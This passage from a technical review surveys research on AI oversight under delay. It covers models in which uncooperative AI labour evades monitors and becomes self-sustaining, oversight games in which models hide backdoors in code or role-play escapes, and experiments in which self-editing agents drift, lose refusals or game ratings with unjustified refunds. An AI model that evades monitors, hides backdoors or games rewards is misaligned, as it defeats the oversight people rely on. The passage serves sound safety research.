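Nothing in either model is irreversible. A runaway population can pass the 40% line, fall back below it and pass it again, and the paper classifies this as instability rather than loss. If the line were an absorbing threshold, a population that crossed it once could not return.

This would change which delays are safe, even among those below the critical delay. Suppose that in the worked case a radical share of 70% is irreversible. With no delay, the share rises from a low starting level to 63% and stays there. With a delay of 0.4, the resting point is still stable, but the share overshoots it and reaches about 71% before the delayed punishment can stop the rise. In the reversible model the share would still settle at 63%, but here it can't fall back to that level.

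A rough limit on the delay follows from the worst that can happen while the overseer is behind. After the radical share rises past $x^*$, it can keep rising for at most one delay, because from then on the overseer is responding to a share above the resting point. If no punishment at all landed during that time, the ratio of radical to ordinary agents would grow by a factor of $e^{aT}$. So a population that starts below $x^*$ never reaches an irreversible share $L$ if

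$$T<\frac1a\ln\frac{L/(1-L)}{x^*/(1-x^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is the harm time of a population that leaves its resting point with no punishment to restrain it, so the limit has the same form as the one for stopping a process once. For $L=0.7$ the limit is 0.16, about a third of the critical delay. For $L=0.9$ it is 0.84, so with a delay between 0.47 and 0.84 the population would oscillate indefinitely but never reach the irreversible level. The limit is conservative because some punishment usually takes effect. It also ignores random fluctuations, which could carry a finite population past $L$ at any delay.

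If crossing the line even once were irreversible, the simulation's percentages of runaway runs would be minimum estimates of loss. Runs that crossed only in the first half, which the labels ignore, would also be lost. Longer runs would give the population more chances to cross. Averages would be a poor warning sign, since a run can pass 40% while its average stays below 30%.

Learning would probably also give less protection. A Q-learning agent starts with an empty table and learns to avoid radical behaviour only after the overseer has punished it. In Itkin's runs, the agents took 100 to 200 steps to form stable habits, and a population that crossed an absorbing line during that period would have no later steps in which to use what it had learned.

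### Games in which delay does no harm

Researchers studied evolutionary games with delay well before anyone applied this work to AI agents, and they found that delay doesn't always destabilize a population. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (Alboszta and Miękisz, 2004) shows that delay can either destabilize the population or leave it stable in the same game. The game has two strategies, each of which does better when it is rare, so without delay the population settles at a stable mix.

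In their first model, players imitate strategies that earned high payoffs some time ago. The mix of strategies is stable only when the delay is short. As the time steps shrink, the model approaches an equation that Tao and Wang studied in 1997. The critical delay in that equation has the same form as Itkin's, but with a constant payoff slope in place of the slope of the punishment curve.

In the second model, the delay lies between earning a payoff and producing offspring, and the mix is stable however long this takes. When imitators act on old information, the population keeps moving in the direction it indicates until newer information arrives, by which time the population may have gone too far. Late offspring instead pull the population towards a mix that always lies between the mix at the time their parents played and the resting mix, so they cannot drive the swings outward. A company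 that replaces its agents with copies of those that did well last month might resemble the second model more than the first, though Alboszta and Miękisz did not include an overseer.

Itkin cites further results on whether delay destabilises the mix of strategies in a population. Wesson and colleagues proved in 2016 that delay can cause lasting swings in two-strategy games. Iijima found in 2012 that in one class of models with discrete time steps, the mix remains stable at any delay. Wettergren found in 2023 that separate delays on costs and benefits make the mix alternate between stable and unstable as the delays change. This last result is relevant to oversight because misbehaviour often brings its benefit immediately and its punishment later.

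Delay can also be harmless if only some of the feedback is late. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues show that if at most half of all interactions have delayed consequences, the mix is stable for any length of delay. If three quarters do, the critical delay is about 1.7 times as long as when all of them do. The mix is also stable when delays are exponentially distributed, whatever the average delay, because much of the feedback is always recent.

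The population in Itkin's equation follows the same linear rule near its resting point, so the result also applies there. An overseer that based half of its punishments on current information could be slow with the other half without causing lasting swings. Uneven delays did far more harm to the forecasting overseer in feedback theory because the deviation there grew by itself, whereas this population does not drift by itself near its resting point. The population could still overshoot, so this kind of stability would not protect it if an irreversible level were nearby.

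### When the overseer's labels are also wrong

Real overseers make mistakes as well as acting late. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), a companion to the first paper, adds errors to a similar simulation. Each of the 240 agents also produces harmless, productive or dangerous content. The overseer sees only an unreliable classifier's labels, and it punishes content labelled dangerous more heavily when it comes from a "bridge", one of the 12% of agents that connect different communities.

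Itkin measures the damage with a "governance loss" that combines dangerous activity the overseer misses at bridges, false accusations at bridges, and the overall amount of punishment. With a classifier that often mistakes innocent content for dangerous content, the loss rose from 0.039 to 0.088. The average usefulness of the population's output barely changed, so an overseer that tracked only this average would have missed the damage.

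One experiment combined seven delays with four levels of classifier quality, in 1,400 runs. Runaway occurred in 6% of runs at delays of up to 4 steps, 16% at 6 steps and 30% at 8 steps, almost regardless of the classifier. The error-prone classifier added about 0.05 to the governance loss at every delay. Itkin concludes that delay and noise do separate damage and need separate remedies, since faster reactions reduce the swings and better labels reduce the harm to bridges.

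The design makes this separation likely. The overseer computes its alarm from what the agents actually did, and the classifier's labels affect only how heavily it punishes some of the bridges, so noise can barely affect the loop that produces the swings. The governance loss uses averages over time, and delay mostly changes the timing of punishment rather than its amount. The statistical test found no sign of an interaction between delay and noise, but Itkin did not test whether the effects were close enough to count as independent.

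Randomness and delay do combine in other models. *Stochasticity and Time Delays in Evolutionary Games* (2011) adds randomness to delay in three models of finite populations, and in two of them a lasting cycle replaces the stable mix. Noise would also lengthen the observation delay of an overseer whose alarm depended on the labels, because the overseer would need more labels to detect a change.

Delay can also make punishment ineffective without causing swings. Itkin cites Truong and colleagues (2025), who used real data to calibrate a simulation of how platforms remove illegal content. The benefit of removal fell steeply as takedowns slowed, and became negligible once they took longer than about two weeks.

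## Models in which oversight and agents both improve

In the models considered so far, the overseer's tools stay much the same while the agents change. But AI developers use AI systems to build and check new ones, so oversight may improve along with the agents. It may also deteriorate if systems meant to help with oversight start to undermine it. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models both possibilities. With its central estimates, about a quarter of the AI labour that builds new AI systems ends up working against oversight. That figure depends on several values that nobody has measured, so the model is more useful for finding which values matter than for predicting an outcome.

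### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

EleutherAI divides this labour into a cooperative pool, which tends to produce successors that are easier to oversee and correct, and an uncooperative pool, which tends to produce ones that are harder to. Each pool therefore reproduces itself. EleutherAI classifies work task by task, so one system can contribute to both pools.

Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, for example when a training method rewards hiding mistakes. EleutherAI calls this *leakage* and applies the term to human developers too. It assumes that uncooperative work never produces cooperative successors by accident, because carelessness seldom makes a system easier to oversee.

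Let $q$ be the uncooperative share of AI labour and $h$ the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Let $\ell$ be the leakage rate, $r$ how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and $f$ the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. Slightly simplified, the equation for the uncooperative share is

$$q'=\gamma\left[\frac{(1-f)\,G}{F}-q\right],\qquad G=\ell\,(1-q+h)+r\,q.$$

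$G$ is the uncooperative output before any repair, made up of leakage and self-reproduction. Fixes intercept a fraction $f$ of it. Total new output is $F=1-q+h+rq-\delta fG$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of intercepted work that is lost, as when a filter discards it. The rest becomes cooperative work, as when developers retrain a faulty model. The share $q$ rises whenever the uncooperative pool's share of new output exceeds its share of existing labour.

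The prime marks the change per unit of model time. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72, which is 7.2 months if AI labour doubles every five months. Human labour stays fixed, so $h$ shrinks as AI labour grows. The turnover rate $\gamma$ is 1.75 in the central case, based on one major model release about every six months.

### Finding faults, fixing them and hiding them

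The fraction $f$ depends on three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour. Developers have a stock $b$ of faults they know about but have not fixed, and a stock $s$ of faults they have fixed. Together these make up "detect-and-fix coverage". Against them stands a stock $z$ of *failure surfaces*, the ways of misbehaving that monitors do not cover. The stocks change according to

$$b'=\frac{m\,(1-q+h)}{F}-\rho b-b,\qquad s'=\rho b-s,\qquad z'=c+\frac{v\,m\,q}{F}-z.$$

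Humans and cooperative AI produce new coverage at rate $m$, and developers fix known faults at rate $\rho$. Failure surfaces grow because more capable systems bring new ways to fail even if none of them hides anything, which gives the constant $c$. They also grow because uncooperative labour works on evading monitors, and $v$ is the ratio of the evasion it produces to the monitoring that the same amount of cooperative labour would produce. The terms $-b$, $-s$ and $-z$ appear because a stock of a given size covers less of the work as AI labour grows.

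The observed fraction of misbehaviour is $(b+s)/(b+s+z)$, and the fixed fraction $f$ is $s/(b+s+z)$. A larger uncooperative pool lowers both fractions because it adds to the failure surfaces and leaves less cooperative labour to build coverage.

### Where delay enters

Observation delay appears in this model as faults that nobody has found yet, and action delay as known faults that nobody has fixed. Once the stocks have settled, the fixed share of known faults is

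$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}=\frac{1}{1+D},$$

where $D=1/\rho$ is the average repair time on the model's clock. EleutherAI estimates it from five of Anthropic's model cards, the documents that the company publishes with new models. In these, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour fell by half about every four months. That corresponds to an average repair time of 5.8 months, against a clock unit of 7.2, so developers have fixed about 56% of the faults they know about. If monitors observe half of all misbehaviour, $f$ is about 28%.

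Slower repair lowers $f$ gradually, so the model has no critical delay beyond which corrections cause growing swings. The turnover rate $\gamma$ affects how quickly the uncooperative share approaches its long-run level, but not the level itself.

EleutherAI concludes that faster AI progress brings the same outcome sooner. This is true only because the model ties every rate, including the rate of repair, to the growth of AI labour. Suppose AI labour doubled every 2.5 months while developers still took four months to halve a known kind of misbehaviour. Then $\rho$ would fall from 1.27 to about 0.63. With the other central values unchanged, the equations would no longer settle at 25%, and the uncooperative pool would eventually take over completely. EleutherAI acknowledges that human-paced limits could stop model turnover from keeping pace with AI labour, but such limits also affect repair,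 where they change the outcome.

### The central case

EleutherAI starts the uncooperative pool at 5% of AI labour. It treats a share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. With the central values, the pool settles at about 25%.

The uncooperative share of AI labour stops at 25% because interception by fixes then offsets leakage. Out of every 100 units of AI labour, the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, and leakage of 6.2% from the 75 cooperative units adds 4.7 more. Fixes intercept about 19% of these 29.7 units, which leaves 24. Interception also destroys some work, so total output is 96 units, of which 24 is again 25%. The interception rate is below its initial 28% because evasion has grown and monitoring has shrunk.

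The share of uncooperative AI can rise from 5% even though leakage stays constant. EleutherAI estimates that AI currently speeds up AI development by about 20%, so humans still do most of the work and uncooperative AI has little influence on later systems. As AI labour grows, uncooperative AI's ability to reproduce itself matters more. Without self-reproduction, leakage would leave the share near 5%.

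The long-run share would fall below 10% if leakage were under 3% (about half the central estimate), if uncooperative labour were at least 30% worse than cooperative labour at reproducing itself, if developers put three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known faults six times as fast. Even extremely fast repair alone would leave the share at about 8%. Cutting the action delay does not make up for poor observation, because developers can fix only the faults they have found.

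### A state that sustains itself

The model's closest equivalent to irreversible harm is a pool made up entirely of uncooperative labour, which nothing inside the model can reverse. No cooperative labour is left to build monitoring, the old coverage becomes negligible as AI labour grows, and uncooperative systems keep producing more of themselves.

With the central values, and once the monitoring stocks have settled, the share drifts towards this state only if it starts above roughly 93%. Below that it falls back towards 25%, but very slowly. From 50%, it falls by about one percentage point each time AI labour doubles. These figures follow from the equations, though EleutherAI warns that the model becomes unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large. A large pool might sabotage cooperative work directly, whereas in the model it only reproduces and evades detection.

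A small pool can also grow without any leakage if it reproduces well enough, which requires $(1-f)\,r$ to be greater than about 1. At the present estimate of $f$, uncooperative labour would have to reproduce about 39% better than cooperative labour. EleutherAI sampled advantages of up to 35%, so a modest fall in monitoring or repair could push some of its sampled cases past the threshold.

### How quickly failure comes, and how visible it is

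EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line in the long term. For the other runs, it measures time from when AI labour equals human labour, which is about a year away on its central estimate. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run passed 20% about 1.4 years after that point. The fastest quarter passed it within about five months, the fastest tenth at around the point of equality, and the slowest quarter after more than three years. The central case is slower than most of these runs, reaching 10% after about 1.4 years and 20% after more than five.

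Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. When AI labour equals human labour, finding that observed misbehaviour is no higher than today raises the chance that a run stays below 10% in the long term from 35% to 60%. Finding that it is higher lowers the chance to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the chances are 79% and 22%. Waiting for this clearer reading would take almost another year, by which time a quarter of the runs that end above 20% would already have passed that level. A reassuring reading also proves little, because for every good run there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

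A sudden failure may be easier to see than a gradual one. EleutherAI compares its model with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI systems turns against its developers, and represents this as a jump in leakage to 90%. New uncooperative systems need time to learn to evade detection, so observed misbehaviour rises noticeably before they can hide it. Even if an overseer responded to this warning by increasing both monitoring and the repair rate 30-fold, the uncooperative share would stay just above 10%.

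### What EleutherAI measured and what it guessed

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Measured by OpenAI in production traffic and by Google DeepMind in simulated tasks; plausible range 1–5% |
| Share of misbehaviour observed | 50% | Judgement within a range of 30–90%, from monitoring tests and cybersecurity |
| True uncooperative share now | 5% | Calculated from the two values above |
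| Repair rate $\rho$ | 1.27 | Estimated from falling scores in five model cards and the doubling time |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Chosen between estimates from revenue growth and from computing capacity |
| Leakage $\ell$ | 6.2% | Calculated on the assumption that leakage and repair are now roughly in balance |
| Relative self-reproduction $r$ | 1 | Guess |
| Evasion relative to monitoring $v$ | 2 | Guess |
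| Share of intercepted work destroyed $\delta$ | 0.7 | Guess, but the results depend on it only weakly |

Even the measured values are only indirect evidence for the model's inputs. OpenAI's data come mostly from work unrelated to AI development. Google DeepMind's simulated tasks included incentives to misbehave, and the rate of misbehaviour fell to a fraction of a percent when the tasks became more realistic. The calculated values also depend on the guessed ones. If monitors observed only 30% of misbehaviour, the same observed share of 2.5% would imply a true share of 8.3%.

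Some evidence supports the model, which predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than older audits did. Anthropic's model cards generally show this. EleutherAI proposes saving old models, along with the settings in which developers used them, so that later audits can estimate how much the original ones missed. Because this evidence would always come late, EleutherAI also suggests using older, better-tested systems to do AI development, which would give auditors more time to catch up.

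### Errors in both directions

The model may overstate the danger because it treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although little of it is today. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-reproducing, the pool would settle at about 1.5%. The model also holds policy constant, so developers do not move resources into safety as the share rises. And it leaves out precautions that limit what an uncooperative system can do even when nobody detects its misbehaviour.

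Other simplifications may cause the model to understate the danger. Leakage stays constant, although more ambitious goals may give future systems more reasons to resist oversight. All uncooperative work also reproduces equally well, whereas in practice the kinds that spread best would come to dominate. EleutherAI tested the effect of letting leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time. With moderate fluctuations, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 25–29%, depending on how common extreme values were. With larger fluctuations, it fell to 20–27%.

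A more basic limitation for questions of irreversible harm is that the model tracks how common uncooperative work is, not what that work does. A pool of 5% could cause an irreversible loss in a single action, while a pool of 25% might only slow development. EleutherAI says that treating fluctuations properly would need a model of discrete events in which control is lost.

### Repeated chances to lose control

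In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose a simple model of such events. An overseer faces a test at regular intervals of $\tau$, such as checking each new generation of AI, and failing any test means losing control permanently. If each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of still having control after time $t$ is

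$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

The second expression is the "control half-life", the time after which the overseer has an even chance of having lost control. It is 69 tests at a 1% risk per test and 6.6 tests at 10%. The expression does not include reaction delay because each test is either passed or failed outright. It does depend on speed through $\tau$, and the half-life is half as long if the agent produces successors twice as often.

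Engels and colleagues proposed this calculation as future work and did not estimate $p$ for real AI systems. They did measure how language models perform when a weaker one oversees a stronger one, using four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to stop it. The games were the social deduction game Mafia, debates before a judge, hiding a backdoor in code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the two sides differ by 400 points of general ability on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker one.

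The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. These assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The debate rate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. None of these rates can be used as a value of $p$, because the games are simple, the models only followed instructions to act as adversaries, and talking about an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

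The games are also relevant to EleutherAI's guess about evasion and monitoring. In debate and the escape game, more capable models were better overseers but little or no better at defeating oversight. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from greater ability because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. A single ratio for all kinds of work, such as EleutherAI's $v=2$, probably leaves out large differences between them.

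The exponential decline in the chance of keeping control depends on the risk staying constant from test to test. If the first test carries a 10% risk and better oversight halves the risk with each later test, the overseer has about an 81% chance of keeping control forever. This requires oversight to improve faster than the agents do, but in EleutherAI's central case the agents improve faster.

Uncertainty about the risk also affects the chance of passing a series of tests. If there is an even chance that every test carries a 2% risk and an even chance that none carries any, the average risk per test is initially 1%. The chance of passing all 100 tests in a series is then 57%, compared with 37% if each test has a known, independent risk of 1%. Engels and colleagues caution that real oversight steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or offset each other.

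### How long an agent can go without review

An overseer can also choose how often to intervene. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) estimates how long a system of AI agents can run before its work falls below an acceptable standard. The average time is

$$T_{\text{auto}}=\frac{C-p_{\min}-\lambda H}{\mu}.$$

Here $C$ is the best quality the system can sustain, $p_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable quality, and $\mu$ is how fast quality drifts downwards. The term $\lambda H$ is the quality lost to complexity, where $H$ measures in bits how unpredictable the agents' choices of route, tool and timing are. Azevedo's example is a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 work items. Its best quality is 0.86, its lowest acceptable quality is 0.75, and it loses 0.046 to complexity, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. Quality drifts down by 0.012 per unit of time, so the workflow can run for an average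 of 5.3 units.

Azevedo sets the minimum frequency of human intervention at one per $T_{\text{auto}}$, which leaves too little margin. In the underlying model, a few runs last much longer than average, so more than half fall below the standard before the average time. Quality also keeps falling while reviewers look for the problem and fix it, so the interval has to include this delay. If they need two units of time, they should start no later than 3.3 units after the last intervention, even before allowing for randomness.

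The buffer is especially vulnerable to self-change. In Azevedo's simulations, each bit of complexity lowers quality by about 0.02. If an agent adopted tools that gave it three additional evenly balanced yes-or-no choices (three bits), the buffer would shrink from 0.064 to 0.004, and the average time from 5.3 units to 0.3. A review schedule set before the change would be far too slow, even though the drift rate had not changed.

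Successful correction can also delay detection of a decline in the agent's own work. In the example, one stage produces correct work 62% of the time, and checking raises this to 90%, so the checkers catch about 74% of errors. At that rate, if the agent's own accuracy fell by ten percentage points, accuracy after checking would fall by only 2.6 points. An overseer watching the finished work might take this for ordinary variation, so Azevedo recommends recording quality both before and after correction.

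Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory. In these simulations, doubling the drift rate halves the available time, as the theory predicts, but the formula overestimates that time by about 20%. The agents do not adapt to the reviewers, and the drift rate in the worked example comes from a reconstruction.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) instead uses measured drift in a firm's deployed agent to estimate how long an evaluation stays informative if the firm makes no deliberate changes to the agent. Uncertainty about the agent's reliability grows with the square root of time, quickly at first and then more slowly. After about five weeks it is as large as the biggest change that followed any update. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so it is hard to base a review schedule even on measured drift. The estimate applies only to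 this agent and this period. An agent whose supplier can replace the underlying model without notice would probably drift faster.

### Making the agent wait for authorisation

The overseer can also gain time by slowing the agent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that gains abilities by testing ideas, most of which give it no new abilities. With probability $\beta$, the agent picks the most productive idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. A "superintelligent" agent has $\beta=0.9$ and a regular one has $\beta=0.1$. Each test takes the same time for both. In some versions, ten of the possible advances also require a slow authorisation.

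In a digital setting, where tests are fast, the regular agent took 8.6 times as long as the superintelligent one to make every available advance. With authorisation, it took only 2.8 times as long. A small calculation explains the difference. Let the superintelligent agent's original time be 1, and suppose both agents spend the same additional time $W$ waiting. Then

$$\frac{8.6+W}{1+W}=2.8,$$

so $W$ is about 3.2. Authorisation makes the superintelligent agent take 4.2 times as long as before but slows the regular agent by a factor of only about 1.4. The same value of $W$ predicts that an agent choosing almost at random would take 19 times as long as the superintelligent one, and in the simulation it took 18 times as long.

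The superintelligent agent's fourfold slowdown matters more to the overseer than its reduced lead over other agents. If the agent must pass these default-stop gates before it can cause harm, harm time becomes longer, as in Pesce's reactor comparison.

Physical experiments slow the agent even more. When each test took 100 times as long, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Luuk therefore recommends requiring physical steps, such as hardware keys, for important digital actions.

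The simulation does not include an overseer or any harm, so it cannot show how often the extra time would prevent a loss. Luuk chose the delays and the agents' abilities rather than measuring them in real systems. Intelligence in the model affects only which idea an agent tests next, but a real agent might invent a faster test or run many tests at once.

Luuk acknowledges that these measures fail if an agent bypasses them and acts before anyone can respond, which is most likely in purely digital settings such as automated financial transfers. Developers also have a commercial reason to weaken approval gates.

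## Experiments on language-model agents that edit themselves

Most of the models above assume that we know how fast an agent drifts and how much of a change someone can still undo after a delay. Researchers have begun to measure both in language-model agents that can rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. Such agents can become less safe through ordinary work, without an attacker, and deleting a bad edit doesn't always restore the earlier behaviour. But measured drift differs so much between agents that no single rate would work in the formulas for all of them, and no one has yet measured the effect of the overseer's delay.

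### Reverting an edit after memory has changed

Tallam argues that overseers should set the pace of review by the deepest layer still changing, rather than by the layer that is easiest to read. Suppose an agent edits its self-description, stores memories under the new description and retrains on those memories every night. An overseer who reads the description once a week can easily restore the old text, but by then the agent has trained several times on memories shaped by the edit.

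Taken literally, the rule would require fewer reviews of an agent that began to retrain itself, because in Tallam's illustrative scores a model's weights change less often than its memory. The rule makes more sense as a deadline by which the overseer should review an edit, before a deeper layer absorbs it. In this example, the deadline is the nightly retraining.

Tallam tested part of this argument on an agent running gpt-4.1-mini. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then interacted with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to remember. Afterward, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

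The score for the decisive style was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edit and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

The same calculation gives 65% for the agent's bias towards immediate action and 94% for its loss of thoroughness. The result is preliminary because the experiment covered only one model family and five tasks. The experiment also had no condition in which the agent gathered memories under its original description. The memories recorded that users wanted speed, so the agent might have become more decisive even if nobody had edited its description.

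A follow-up used two models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three repetitions. It measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer, instead of using a judge. By this measure, 78% and 80% of the change survived. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general reaction to a changed prompt.

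The "memory" in the follow-up was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, written beforehand and identical whichever description the agent had, so it could not carry any effect of the edit. With gpt-4o-mini, adding the list alone changed the answers about as much (0.149) as editing the description alone (0.153). The follow-up therefore shows only that extra text in the prompt changes a model's answers. Neither experiment varied how long the edit stayed in place, so the idea that a longer wait leaves less to restore is still untested.

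Other work supports the narrower point that removing the source of an error may not remove its effects. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that recorded the wrong label for a button, derived a statement from that record, and then stored a short answer based on the statement. Deleting the faulty memories did not restore the right answer, and the repair also had to rerun the steps that had used them.

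An overseer's deadline may be set by an event, such as a context reset, rather than by elapsed time. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory by hand. The agent often noticed the change while the conversation that had produced the fact was still available, but never after a context reset had discarded that conversation. The paper gives no counts for this test. If the pattern is general, an overseer who arrives an hour after such a reset could be much worse off than one who arrives an hour before it.

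### Edits with no working undo

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's useful edits to itself leave it unable to return to its earlier state. The edits changed the agent's harness, the software around the model that holds its settings, prompts, tools and files. For each edit, the model also had to write one program to record the information needed for recovery and another to undo the edit using that information.

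An edit can destroy the old value, so the recovery program needs a record of it. For example, if an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60. If the setting did not exist before the edit, the program has to delete it instead of restoring an old value.

An edit counted as undone only if the restored harness matched the earlier one in every part the test tracked, ignoring details such as file timestamps. Recovery also had to succeed from starting states the model had not seen, in at least 19 of 20 that were similar to the original and at least 19 of 20 that had a different structure.

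On 600 tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced 478 edits that improved the agent, of which 281 passed the recovery test and 197 (41%) failed it. Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed recovery, using several standard kinds of feedback from the test, but it repaired none of them. An "oracle", a fixed program with privileged access to the earlier state, could recover 191 of the 197.

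Most of this gap came from the limited set of recovery commands. The original set could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing, but not, for example, files or the order of processing steps. Even the oracle recovered only 48 edits with it. When Sah and colleagues added the missing commands, the model itself recovered 180. On 300 new tasks with 100 hidden states each, its success rate was lower, between 35% and 50% depending on how strictly the recoveries were tested beforehand. The zero therefore means that an overseer who has not prepared for a kind of edit may be unable to undo it afterwards, not that the edits were irreversible in principle.

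Plain snapshots did better than model-written recovery. One comparison tested selective undo, which removes one edit while keeping other changes. When the other changes affected different parts of the harness from the edit being removed, snapshots succeeded in all 300 cases and *EvoUndo*'s method in 243. When they affected the same part, the figures fell to 159 and 131.

This suggests one way delay could make an edit harder to undo, although Sah and colleagues did not vary delay. Suppose each later edit has a 10% chance of touching the same part as the bad one. The chance that at least one has touched that part is 10% after one edit, 41% after five and 88% after 20. An overseer could still restore the whole snapshot, but would lose every useful edit made since.

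"Undone" here also refers only to the agent. The test does not model payments, messages or other companies' systems, so a perfect score would not have recovered the money in the invoice case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three tasks that people often call rollback: correcting what the agent has stored, repairing half-finished work, and reversing effects on the outside world. It describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Most of these systems keep no record linking a bad memory to the actions it influenced, so an overseer who finds the memory would not know which actions to repair.

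### How fast agents drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents had changed themselves through ordinary work. One coding agent summarised lessons from past software tasks and used them on new ones. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any such memory, and 54.4% after three rounds. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after three rounds, it neither refused nor succeeded.

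The pattern of drift depended on what was changing. When models trained themselves on data they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In a customer-service agent that learned from stored experience, safety stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shao and colleagues tested this agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds. According to its logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

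A forecast based on the first 50 rounds would have predicted no drift. An overseer reading every transaction might have noticed the refund, though, so there was some warning of the collapse. Each test had only ten questions, so it could have missed smaller changes.

Later studies also find drift, but the amount varies widely. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed a web-browsing agent through more than 800 updates on harmless tasks. The success rate of attacks in a separate safety test rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had changed themselves with otherwise similar agents that had not. The changed agents failed on safety in 32% of 3,435 attempts, and the unchanged agents failed in 24%. Because the tasks were stress tests, the difference between these rates is more informative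 than either rate alone.

These results are hard to use in the feedback equations. If the rate of harmful behaviour is taken as the deviation, then at the observed average growth rate the web agent's deviation would double about every 10,000 updates, and the coding agent's in a little over half a round. Updates and rounds are different units, and converting either into hours requires knowing how many the agent completes per hour. Two measurements also aren't enough to tell whether a deviation grows exponentially, grows linearly or jumps.

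*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) found that unauthorised changes to financial records became more common in all three lines of self-changing agents, while the success rate of attacks rose in only two. An overseer who tracked only the success rate of attacks would have missed the deterioration in the third line.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also concludes that existing studies do not establish how common drift is when nobody is trying to cause it. It recommends giving agents a stream of harmless tasks, applying the same safety tests throughout, and recording which edits the agent kept and which it rejected. The web-browsing experiment follows the first two of these recommendations, but it covers only one agent.

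Shao and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift they had measured. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 28% of the drop. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of its original level. The coding agent's underlying model had not changed, so erasing its memory would presumably restore its original caution, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned. The researchers applied each remedy only after the drift, so the experiments don't show whether an earlier correction would have recovered more.

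### Testing an edit before it becomes permanent

An overseer can avoid some of these repairs by testing edits before the agent keeps them. According to *PACE* (2026), the usual rule is to keep any edit that scores higher than the current version on a small set of test tasks. Some useless or harmful edits pass this test by luck, so an agent that repeatedly proposes edits will accumulate them even when no real improvement is available.

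The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two that contain behaviour worth protecting. To pass, a new rule must raise the score it was meant to improve by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, without lowering any measured score by that much.

In 16 pairs of runs, one with the gate and its repair system and one without, replay led to the rejection of 383 proposed rules. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the fault they addressed but damaged something that had worked before. A test of only the original fault would have accepted all 211. Because the 55% is a share of rejected rules, it doesn't measure how often self-edits cause damage. Agents with the system completed more tasks in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences had confidence intervals that excluded zero.

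The gate delays making a proposed rule permanent, but the rule can already influence the agent during its trial. If no suitable session is available for replay, the trial consists of the agent's next three sessions, so the rule could cause an irreversible loss before the gate rejects it. The gate's scores also measured how well the agent did its tasks, not whether it behaved safely. To protect against irreversible harm, an overseer would need to test new rules where the agent cannot take irreversible actions, or combine the gate with a check on the agent's actions.

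### Checking each irreversible action

*ReplayRCA* measures how well a model can carry out such a check. When a supervisor replaces one of the agent's actions, the researchers restore the simulated back office to that point and let the same agent continue from the replacement action five times. The supervisor's score is the agent's success rate in these runs minus its success rate when it repeats its original action, so the supervisor gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have corrected by itself.

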